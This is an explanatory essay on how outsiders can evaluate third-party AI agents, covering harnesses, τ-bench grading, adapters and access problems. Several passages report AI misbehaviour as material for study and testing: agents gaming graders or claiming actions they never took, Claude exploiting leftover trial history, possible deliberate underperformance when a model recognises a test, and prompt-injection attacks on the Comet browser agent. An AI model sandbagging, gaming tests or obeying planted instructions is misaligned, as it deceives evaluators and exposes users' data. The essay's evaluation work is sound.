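# Evaluating AI agents built by others, and whether one general test harness can do it

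## What is tested when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as looking something up, changing something, reading the result and continuing from there. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers and operate internal systems, and someone has to find out whether an agent works before people rely on it. Often the team that built the agent does this, with access to its code, prompts and logs. Sometimes an outsider does, such as a prospective customer or a research group, who may have no access to any of these. The agent is then called a third-party agent. An outsider who has to test many unfamiliar agents would like one piece of test software that works with all of them or, failing that, an easy way to make a new test for each.

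### The model and the software around it

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It has no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool, but another program has to execute that request, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains.

That other program is the scaffold, which consists of the agent's own prompts, tools, memory and control loop. On each pass through the loop, the scaffold sends the model instructions and the history so far, and the model returns a message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or the run reaches a limit.

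Scaffolds vary widely in size. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, and OpenAI's Codex keeps a memory between sessions. The score from testing any of these agents reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also points out. This matters because the same model can score differently in a different scaffold.

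The word "harness" has more than one meaning. Software testers have long used it for the scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for the program that runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the results. More recently, engineers began using it for the agent's own software as well. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces this history and distinguishes the two current senses by their loops. An evaluation harness loops over tasks and collects a score for each, while an agent's harness loops inside one task, from reasoning to action to observation and back. Barbaste and colleagues describe the difference as "Same word, opposite direction of wrapping," since an evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it and an agent's harness wraps a model to make it act.

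Authors use "harness" in different senses, sometimes within one paper. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) uses it in one section for a part of the agent under test and in a later one for the sandbox that runs the test. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the agent's filesystem and browser as part of the harness. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that calls the model. The least confusing usage is to call all of the agent's own software the scaffold and to keep "evaluation harness" for the evaluator's software, which sets the tasks, runs the agent, records what happens and computes the scores.

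### A refund, tested from start to finish

*τ-bench* (short for Tool-Agent-User; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents that shows all the parts at work. Half of it is set in an online shop.

The environment is whatever the agent can read or change during a test. Here it is three databases holding 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One order, placed by a customer named Mei Davis, includes a blue steel water bottle at $54.04. The agent cannot open the databases directly. It has 15 tools, seven of which write to the databases, and a written policy to follow. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints policy text that requires the agent to first identify the customer by email or by name and postcode. Before any return, exchange or cancellation, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The shop accepts only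 one return or exchange per delivered order.

A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each task in τ-bench has two parts, both hidden from the agent. The first is an instruction for a second language model, which plays the customer. In one task, the customer, Mei, wants to return a bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The second part lists the database changes a correct agent would make and the facts it must tell the customer.

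A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluation harness fills the databases and gives the agent its tools and policy.
2. The simulated customer sends an opening message.
3. The agent finds Mei's account by name and postcode, then looks up her order and the prices of cheaper beds and chairs. These calls only read.
4. The agent writes that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, explains that she can have only one of them, and asks her to confirm.
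5. She picks the return. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card, and the order's status changes to "return requested".
6. The simulated customer ends the conversation with a stop marker, and the harness hands the result to the grader.

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. In τ-bench it is a short program that computes

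$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one that the annotated return would produce. The second is 1 only if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" both occur in what the agent wrote to Mei. If either check fails, the run scores zero.

Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory (other names are transcript, trace and rollout). One trial does not tell an evaluator much. Both the agent and the simulated customer sample their words at random, so the same agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes *all* of k trials of a task. If the evaluator runs n trials and c of them succeed, the estimate for that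 task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With three successes in four trials, the estimate for two passes in a row is 3/6, or one half. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tried in 2024, passed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, while its pass^8 was roughly 25%. The model is long out of date, but a shop that serves thousands of customers still cares more about the second kind of number.

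### Why the agent's reply is not enough

Suppose the agent had told Mei that her return was on its way but had never called the return tool. The conversation would look fine, but her order would be unchanged. This is why Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked", but the evaluation should check whether the airline's database contains a reservation. El Filali and Bedar make the same point about email, where the evaluation should read the test mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent the message.

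Comparing the reply with an answer key would also fail good agents, because there are many acceptable ways to tell Mei about $54.04 and the customer's side of the conversation changes from trial to trial. The final database has one correct state, because Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran and rewrote each instruction until only one outcome was possible. Comparing whole databases also detects unintended changes that the reply wouldn't reveal, such as the agent cancelling some other order as well as returning the bottle. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine apps, also has tests for unintended changes, according to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

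Still, checking the final state misses some failures. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent which issues the return without asking Mei first would break the policy and pass anyway. A worse problem, found later, is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and the reply doesn't have to contain any particular fact. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent which stops immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. An agent that gives the customer all the data passes 40% and 9.6%.

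A careful evaluator also wants the trajectory, because only the trajectory shows whether the agent asked for confirmation before it wrote to the database. In a guide, Anthropic sketches a refund test that combines a state check that the refund went through, a check of the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded at most $100, a limit of ten turns, and a language model that judges whether the agent explained itself clearly. In the same guide, Anthropic warns against requiring one fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor of τ-bench because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

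The test itself can also be at fault. *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version of Sierra's benchmark, corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the older parts. Many of these corrections came from outside audits, notably one by Amazon. *J-tau* (2026) still lists unsolvable tasks among the benchmark's limitations. The simulated customer is another weak point. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared model-played customers with human ones on τ-bench and found that they behave differently. When an agent fails, the cause may therefore lie in the agent, the task, the simulated customer or the grader, and someone usually has to read the trajectory to find out which.

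### Four agents that differ where it matters

τ-bench comes with its own tools and policy for the agent, so the agent fits the test from the start. Agents built elsewhere do not, and they fail to fit in different ways.

A coding agent that runs in a terminal is probably the easiest kind to test, because its environment is a set of files and programs, which are easy to copy. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, read and edit files in a folder and run commands. An evaluator can install such an agent, give it a copy of a software project with a fault to fix, and then run the project's tests to see whether the fault is gone and nothing else broke.

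A web-browsing agent hosted by its vendor works from screenshots of pages and acts by clicking and typing. The vendor runs the model and the scaffold on its own servers, so the evaluator may have little more than a text box for requests. Scoring depends on who owns the website. WebArena, a benchmark for browsing agents, checks the site's database to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page could appear without one. An evaluator can do this with a shop built for the test, but can't inspect the database behind somebody else's live website.

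The refund agent works inside a company's systems. Its tools are the company's own interfaces, which affect real customers and real money and do not always behave as documented. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by planting defects in a simulated company's interface. In one, a write succeeds but reports a timeout. An agent that tries again after such a timeout might issue the refund twice, and a test whose tools always work as documented would never reveal it.

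The last example is a personal assistant with access to its owner's email and a lasting memory. GAIA2, a benchmark that Meta and Hugging Face released in 2025, covers part of this with a simulated smartphone that has email, calendar, contacts and files. An agent's short-term memory is the history within one run, while its long-term memory is kept in outside storage and fed back to the model by the scaffold in later sessions. If an evaluator restores the mailbox between two trials but not this storage, the assistant can start the second trial with notes from the first. Anthropic had a similar problem on some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

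### Three meanings of "generic"

People who call an evaluation harness generic can mean quite different things by it.

A general harness may be one that is generic across tasks, meaning that it runs many tests through the same machinery. Harbor, an evaluation harness that runs agents in containers (sealed-off packages of software), has a standard format for tasks and graders. Its registry includes *tau3-bench*, which has 375 customer-service tasks from four industries in that format, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for the command line.

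Or they may mean generic across models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%. Swapping models is comparatively easy, because a model takes in text and returns text, and the evaluator supplies everything else. The evaluator then also has to do the elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the system can give. But because the scaffold is the evaluator's own, this kind of test doesn't evaluate anyone's finished agent.

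Testing third-party agents requires a harness that is generic across agents, which is a much stronger property. Such a harness has to accept a complete agent, including a scaffold that the harness's author never saw. Shi and colleagues come close to this. They have coding agents build customer-service agents, then test the results against simulated customers. They fix only the interface through which the finished agent runs. The agent may be one model with a few broad tools or a hierarchy of sub-agents with many narrow ones, and the grader checks only the final database and what the agent told the customer. They used the same procedure to score the agents that Claude Opus 5 built inside Claude Code, which passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, and a reference agent that human experts wrote, which reached 82.2%.

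This is decent evidence that a harness can test an agent regardless of how it works inside. It is weaker evidence about third-party agents, because every builder in the experiment had the required interface before starting. A vendor's browsing agent or a company's refund agent comes with whatever interface suited its own users, so someone has to either write an adapter, which is code that translates between the agent's interface and the test's, or shape the test to the agent. Shaping the test to the agent leads to a per-agent environment, designed around one agent's tools and purpose. This is a kind of ephemeral environment, which the evaluator creates for a test and destroys afterwards.

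## What the agent's builders know that an outside evaluator does not

An evaluator needs information about an agent to write an adapter for it or build an environment around it, and the people who built the agent have most of that information. The team behind a shop's refund agent, for example, knows the refund rules, has a copy of the order database to experiment on, reads the logs and changes the code when a test needs it. An outside evaluator has to ask for these things, find substitutes or test without them.

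### What counts as success

A grader needs a definition of a correct result, and the builder usually has at least a partial one. Anthropic advises teams to draw their first 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, using the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks they already do by hand before each release. An outside evaluator normally doesn't see any of these sources.

If the refund agent turns away a customer who bought a kettle 40 days ago, it is right if the shop accepts returns for 30 days and wrong if the limit is 60. An evaluator can't tell which from the conversation alone. Prohibitions are even harder to determine, because an evaluator can't infer them from watching the agent work. For example, whether a personal assistant may accept a meeting without asking depends on what its owner authorised.

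Builders don't always have a clear statement of what counts as success either. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases. A team that writes its tests late has to infer the success criteria from the live system. An outside evaluator always has to do this, and has no colleague who remembers why a rule exists.

### Tools, accounts and data

The evaluator also needs a list of the agent's tools and what each is allowed to do. If the refund agent can issue store credit as well as card refunds, but the evaluator doesn't know this, a grader that checks only card refunds will miss every mistake with store credit. The evaluator might also fail an agent for not doing something it has no tool for.

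Permission settings also affect how a test runs. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found that some command-line agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. An unattended test of one of these command-line agents will stall at the first confirmation unless the evaluator turns confirmations off, and the agent may then no longer be configured the way customers run it.

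Then the agent needs something to work on. For the coding agent, a public software project is enough. The refund agent needs customers with orders, payments and a history of complaints, and the personal assistant needs a mailbox with years of realistic email. A builder can often use a staging system, which is a private copy of the live one. An outsider who tests on a live account spends real money or writes to real people, and one who invents the data tends to make it too clean. An agent that can find a particular invoice among twelve made-up emails may not be able to find it among twelve thousand.

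### Code, prompts and logs

An evaluator can test an agent without reading its source code or prompts, but has to guess where it is likely to break. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives an example from a Singapore programme that paired outside testers with companies' AI applications. The testing firm Advai attacked Checkmate, a scam- and fact-checking service that works through several steps in sequence. Advai's team knew what each step passed to the next, so they could refine their attacks.

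Inside knowledge also helps explain failures. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarises medical reports and recommends how often to monitor each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared the final output with a doctor's answer, and also checked the facts the model had extracted along the way and the recommendation those facts imply under the standard medical guideline. A wrong recommendation could come from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline, which need different fixes, and a tester could not tell which had happened from the final output alone.

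Outsiders usually can't read an agent's code. Staufer and colleagues classify 23 of the 30 agents they studied as fully closed. The other seven have published their scaffold's code, including two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Logs are more widely available, though only ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions, and another six show only summarised reasoning. If the vendor's browsing agent returns just a final message, the evaluator can't tell which buttons it pressed.

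### A version that stays fixed, and the power to change it

A builder can keep the model, prompts and tools fixed during a test, but an outside evaluator of a hosted browsing agent may not know when the vendor changes them. If the agent passes 62 of 100 tasks on Monday and 70 on Friday, the evaluator can't tell whether the vendor improved it, a website changed or the difference is due to chance, which could easily produce a gap of that size. Unannounced updates affect measures of consistency most. The pass^k estimate is valid only if all the trials of a task come from the same agent, so if the vendor updates the agent halfway through, the estimate combines results from two different agents.

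Even an evaluator on good terms with the developer can lack basic information about the version it is testing. METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November, but didn't learn that the second was final until 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its runs, which it did. Some changes are natural before a model is released, but an ordinary customer testing a hosted agent probably wouldn't be told about such a bug.

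The company that built the agent may not control the model version either. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, picks the underlying model automatically. If a shop built its refund agent on such a platform, last month's tests might have been run on a different model from the one the agent uses now.

Builders can also alter the agent to make it testable. They can point the refund tool at a fake payment service, add a command that wipes the assistant's memory between trials, or set the agent's clock to the day after a return window closes. An outsider has only the controls that the product exposes, and these may not include a way to stop a refund agent that starts paying the wrong customers. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, and some enterprise platforms can only stop all agents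 at once.

### Permission to test

A company that tests its own agent on its own systems can mostly authorize the tests itself, but an outside evaluator may need consent from both the vendor and whoever runs the services the agent uses.

Browsing agents raise this problem most sharply. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that acts on sites for its user. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and filed a complaint against Perplexity in 2025. An evaluator who sends Comet shopping on Amazon fifty times generates the same kind of traffic and may have no way to make the agent identify itself. The dispute concerns the developer and doesn't settle what an evaluator may do. Six of the 30 agents in their survey present themselves to websites much as a person using Chrome would, and only seven publish stable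 identifiers and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them.

A vendor's terms of service may also restrict automated use or the publication of results, and a vendor that shares private information will usually want confidentiality in return. The coding agent is again the simplest case, because the evaluator can own the machine and the copy of the project that the agent works on. But the model behind the agent often runs on someone else's servers, under their terms.

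### How much developers publish

Some of the missing information might be public, and Staufer and colleagues checked this systematically. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents that could act with limited supervision, had a large audience or an important developer, and were available to the public by 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools (they include Claude Code here), five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms.

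For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from documentation, websites, papers and demos, and ran no tests of their own. A second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results. For 23 agents, there is no information about third-party testing. Three have documented third-party testing: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The paper does not explain how it classed the remaining four. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries are empty. The share of empty entries is highest for enterprise platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. So an outsider testing a refund agent, which often runs on an enterprise platform, can expect the least help from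 public documents.

An empty entry means only that no public information was found. The developer may well have tested the agent and kept the results private. The figures also concern safety, and developers disclose somewhat more about capability, with nine of the 30 reporting benchmark scores. On the other hand, the sample may overstate how much developers disclose overall, because it excludes companies' internal agents and agents built for a single narrow purpose. A refund agent that a shop built for itself would be excluded, and its makers seem unlikely to publish more than Google does.

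Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but published results for these models are a poor guide for an outsider evaluating the agents. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score can still fail once a developer connects it to specialised data, guardrails and multi-turn workflows. Staufer and colleagues likewise argue that an agent's risks depend on its tools and degree of autonomy, which model-level documents don't cover.

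### Access by agreement

Evaluators can negotiate for information that isn't public. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what evaluators can gain by doing this and what they give up.

METR wanted to know whether the model, or its likely successors over the next six months, could pose certain catastrophic risks. Running tasks was not enough, because a low score could also mean that OpenAI had suppressed the relevant abilities or that METR had missed a technique for drawing them out. So METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. OpenAI answered, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also got a version of the model that exposed its reasoning, and examined 81 transcripts that included this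 reasoning.

An ordinary customer would not have had access to any of this. But METR did not independently verify OpenAI's answers and says it assumed they were true. The connection that gave access to the reasoning also lacked "zero data retention", a guarantee that the provider keeps no copy of what passes through. An evaluator who accepts such terms risks revealing its test tasks to the developer.

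METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It could still publish anything that relied only on access that is now public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

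This is about the best negotiated access seen in a published case, and METR defends the arrangement as a reasonable pilot. Still, the developer can veto the evidence that an outsider most needs from it. METR was open about this, but readers of other evaluations may not know that such terms exist.

### What testers lacked when the owners were willing

The Singapore programme, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, covered more ordinary software. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched it in February 2025, bringing together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application, not just the model.

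The owners here had agreed to the tests and were helping, so the difficulties that remained are informative. The foundation counted these difficulties by application but did not supply the judgements in the last column.

| Difficulty | Applications, of 17 | Would full access remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 | Partly. Real records need labelling, and rare cases need inventing |
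| Access to the programming interface, or its speed and capacity | 5 | Mostly |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security limits | 5 | Mostly, though duties to customers and patients remain |
| No detailed record of steps inside the application | 4 | Only if the application keeps such a record |
| Access to experts in the subject | 4 | Partly. Their time is scarce for builders too |
| Different results from identical inputs | 3 | No |

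For confidentiality reasons, some testers could not see relevant data or the instructions given to the model, and some could not access the application itself. Ten testers ran the tests on their own platforms. Installing a platform inside the owner's network was difficult in the time available, but a tester could still use one if the application had an interface that outside software could call, or if the owner could export suitably anonymised records. In at least two cases, the owner gave the tester access to a staging system instead. Many pairs of testers and owners spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds of hours.

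These counts probably understate how hard it is for an outsider to evaluate agents. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agentic workflow, while 15 involved summarising text. The organisations had also volunteered to take part. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot cannot show whether testers with better access found more faults.

The programme became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Engagements last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, but the organisers provide no software environment for testing, as OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes. Owners and testers who meet through the scheme have to build or find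 one themselves.

Access helps least with test data, which has the largest number in the table. Changi General Hospital, for instance, had historical patient records, but people had to add new annotations to some of them before an automatic test could use them. Most of the other applications had little historical data.

Writing fair tasks also remains difficult. Anthropic's guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tasks asking for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. An agent could therefore fail by saving a correct script somewhere else. METR found problems in its own tasks too, even though it knew both the tasks and its agent well. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. After METR removed seven problematic tasks, some of which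 were ambiguous or assumed abilities that its agent lacked, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Access also does not stop a model from recognising a test. METR expects that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily tell when it was working on a METR task, so it may have deliberately underperformed. METR found no sign of this in the transcripts but admits that it might not have found any even if it was happening. OpenAI's own testers presumably face the same problem.

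### What builders miss and outsiders can find

Even with full access to their agent, many builders have little systematic evaluation of it, so it would be a mistake to treat their testing as the ideal that outsiders fall short of. Anthropic says teams often get by at first on manual checks and intuition, and learn about regressions from user complaints. The makers of Bolt, a coding product, started writing systematic tests when their agent was already widely used, and took three months to build the system that runs them.

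Sometimes nobody has access to every part of an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business configures an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's, the platform can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. A shop's refund agent built this way has two builders, each with a partial view. An outside evaluator who tests the assembled agent may be the first person to examine it as a whole.

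Builders also want good results. The nine agents with published capability scores often lack published safety evaluations, which Staufer and colleagues see as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which the developer publishes broad principles and selects which evidence to show. The omission could also have an innocent explanation, such as capability benchmarks being easier to run. A customer who reads only what the vendor chose to publish can't tell which explanation is right, and this is the best argument for using an outside evaluator. Partly for this reason, Singapore announced an accreditation programme for independent testers in May 2026, with support from testing firms that stand to gain from it.

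Some useful tests need no inside knowledge. In the Singapore pilot, the firm AIDX ran ready-made content-safety benchmarks against a health service's chatbot, and PRISM Eval sent thousands of hostile messages to Changi Airport's assistant. An insult or a dangerous instruction looks similar in any application, so the tester doesn't need the owner's help to recognise it. The testers did not use standard benchmarks for risks tied to one application, such as incomplete answers drawn from a company's internal documents.

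Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet and no documented third-party testing of it. But in 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious webpage could act as a command to the agent, and that a specially written web address could extract data from services the user had connected. An evaluator can run this kind of test by controlling the page as an attacker would. The evaluator can test a personal assistant in the same way, by sending an email with a planted instruction and seeing whether the assistant obeys it.

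Tests of this kind are much better at proving that a fault exists than at ruling one out. One successful attack is enough to show a vulnerability. If all the attacks fail, the conclusion depends on how many there were. For a fault that appears independently in a share $p$ of runs, the number of runs needed to see it at least once with probability $c$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, and about 30,000 for one that occurs in 0.01%. Raising the chance of catching the rarer fault to 99.99% would take about 92,000 runs. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates around 10,000 prompts in an essay that AI Verify Foundation published with its account of the pilot, but that many would give only a 63% chance. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. A builder can do tens of thousands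 of runs over a weekend, while an outsider with a metered or rate-limited connection may have to stop after a few hundred. Logs and source code would let the outsider choose those few hundred better.

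## Connecting an unfamiliar agent to a test

To take a test, an agent has to receive the task, act on the test's environment and return a result. A test written for one agent often won't work with another. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), agent results are hard to reproduce partly because benchmark scripts make assumptions about an agent's design that not every agent meets. τ-bench, for instance, supplies the tools, but a shop's finished refund agent has its own and may be unable to accept others. Someone then has to write an adapter. A harness that accepts any agent is attractive largely because it should reduce the number of adapters.

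### Counting the adapters

Suppose an evaluator wants to run n agents on m test suites. If every agent and every suite has its own interface, someone has to write an adapter for each pair, up to n × m in total. With one shared interface, each agent and each suite needs one adapter, for a total of n + m. For 10 agents and 6 suites, that means 16 adapters instead of up to 60. Adding an eleventh agent then takes one new adapter instead of up to six.

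With n agents and m test suites, a shared interface needs fewer adapters than connecting each agent to each suite directly whenever (n − 1)(m − 1) > 1. This never holds for a single agent. A team that connects its own agent to six suites by hand writes six adapters, but it would need seven to use an interface that no suite supports yet. Once all six suites support the interface, the team needs only one. A shared interface therefore mostly helps outsiders who test many agents. The builders could write their agent's adapter most easily, but they gain little by adopting the interface before the suites do.

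These totals count every adapter as the same amount of work. But an adapter to a shared interface probably takes longer to write than one for a particular pair, because it has to work with tests that its author has never seen. In the example, the saving disappears if it takes 3.75 times as long. Many of the 60 pairs are also not worth testing, such as a refund agent on a software repair test. If only 20 pairs are worth testing, the saving disappears if a shared adapter takes 1.25 times as long.

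Adapters also need maintenance, because a new version of the agent or the test can break them. A shared interface can carry only what its designers planned for, which may not include screenshots or questions from the agent to the user. An adapter also doesn't supply the accounts, data and success criteria that an outside evaluator lacks.

The ways to connect an agent to a test depend on how much access the evaluator has. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for agents that do scientific research, sorts agents by openness into four groups: agents with public code and a public model, agents with public code and a proprietary model, closed agents with an interface that other programs can call, and closed agents that can only be used through a screen. An evaluator with the code can choose almost any of the methods below, but one who can only use the agent through a screen has to use the last.

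### A function that the harness calls

One way to connect an agent is to wrap it in a single function. The project behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which compared models on τ-bench's airline tasks, uses this method. HAL's evaluation harness accepts any agent that comes with a Python function called `run`, which takes a task and returns a dictionary of responses. With a coding agent, a test goes like this:

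1. The harness starts an isolated container or virtual machine, and copies in the agent's code and the task's files.
2. It calls `run` with the task, such as a description of a fault in a software project.
3. The code inside `run`, which someone has to write for this agent, puts the description into the form the agent expects, starts the agent and waits.
4. When the agent stops, the same code collects the changed files and returns them under the task's identifier.
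5. The harness scores the response with the benchmark's own procedure, saves the logs and deletes the environment.

The harness doesn't depend on anything the agent does between the call and the response, so it handles a single model in a loop the same way as a team of sub-agents. But the evaluator has to be able to start the agent from Python. If a vendor offers an API, `run` can send the task over the internet to a hosted agent, but that agent can't reach the files in the test's container unless the wrapper sends them too.

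Conversations fit this format poorly. A single call gives the customer no way to reply partway through, so on τ-bench the whole exchange has to happen inside `run`, and the wrapper needs code to operate the benchmark's simulated shop. Much of the wrapper is then specific to τ-bench, so it is no longer a general adapter for the agent.

Errors inside the function can also go unreported. If the agent sends requests too quickly and the model provider refuses some of them, the agent should wait and retry, or at least report the problem, but some agents do neither. The harness then receives an unfinished response and marks it wrong, although the failure doesn't reflect the agent's ability. The HAL team lists this among a dozen practical problems it met.

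### The work behind HAL's 21,730 runs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports 21,730 agent runs on its harness, with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, and few evaluators can afford to test at that scale. Costs varied widely by benchmark. Putting one agent through ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, cost over $450. The HAL team cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines at once.

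The team also estimates that setting up a benchmark could take a person-week before HAL and takes hours with it. The paper gives no comparable figure for connecting an unfamiliar agent.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about whether agents need changes. It describes evaluation "without modification to agent code" in one passage and "light-weight modifications" in another. In practice, the team made many changes. Many scaffolds contained code for specific models, so the team added LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different companies in one format. It also rewrote scaffolds that could fail without reporting an error. When OpenAI dropped support for the `stop` setting in its o3 and o4-mini models, several scaffolds broke and needed repairs.

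None of this is hard for someone who can edit the scaffold. An outsider testing a closed agent can't edit it and has to accept whatever the agent does when it meets an error. HAL's results are therefore good evidence that one harness can run many scaffolds whose code is open to the evaluator, but they provide little evidence about finished products.

Connecting the tests was sometimes harder than connecting the agents. The team wanted to include a cybersecurity benchmark but left it for later because it was too difficult to integrate. An agent and a test can also be technically compatible but use different conventions for what a response means. The instructions for AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, require agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer. One scaffold instructed its model to return an answer in any case and separately mark it as unsuccessful. Some models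 then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader scored as a wrong answer.

HAL also shows how few agent-test pairs an evaluator may want. The paper lists ten scaffolds and nine benchmarks, but only 13 of the 90 possible pairs. Eight of the scaffolds appear with one benchmark each, mostly the one they were designed for. Browser-Use, a scaffold for operating websites, appears with two, and a general-purpose scaffold that the team wrote appears with three. Wiring each pair by hand would have taken 13 adapters, while a shared interface needs 19, one for each scaffold and benchmark. The shared harness was still worth building, because the team could use the same logging, cost tracking and machines everywhere and run many models through each scaffold. But those benefits come from sharing infrastructure, and HAL is not yet evidence that agents and tests can be mixed freely.

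### Installing the agent beside the task

A coding agent normally arrives as a program that people install and start from a terminal, so an evaluator can install it in the test's container just as a customer would on a laptop. Harbor, the evaluation harness from the makers of Terminal-Bench, connects most agents this way. Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes the adapter as a small Python class with methods for installing and running the agent and for reading its logs:

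1. Harbor starts the container that belongs to the task.
2. The adapter installs the agent, usually with an ordinary package manager.
3. The adapter passes the task's instruction to the agent as a command, and the agent starts in headless mode, which means without a person at the keyboard.
4. The agent works on the files with its own tools until it stops.
5. The adapter reads whatever log files the agent has left, and the task's test script checks the state of the container.

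This tests something very close to the real product, since the agent keeps its own tools, prompts and control loop. The evaluator doesn't need the source code. Harbor includes adapters for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and several others, so an evaluator can often start testing one of these with a single command.

The agent must be a program that someone outside the company can install, and it must run on the container's operating system without a graphical window. It must also be able to reach its model over the network and work with confirmation prompts turned off.

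Installation can also fail for mundane reasons, such as a dropped download. According to NVIDIA's *agents and sandboxes*, the company's evaluator, which is built on Harbor, retries failed installations of Claude Code and Codex. It also installs a fixed version of each, 2.1.292 of Claude Code and 0.161.0 of Codex, and sets how much reasoning effort Codex and newer Claude models use. Fixing the versions and settings keeps scores comparable from month to month, though customers may be running a newer version with other settings.

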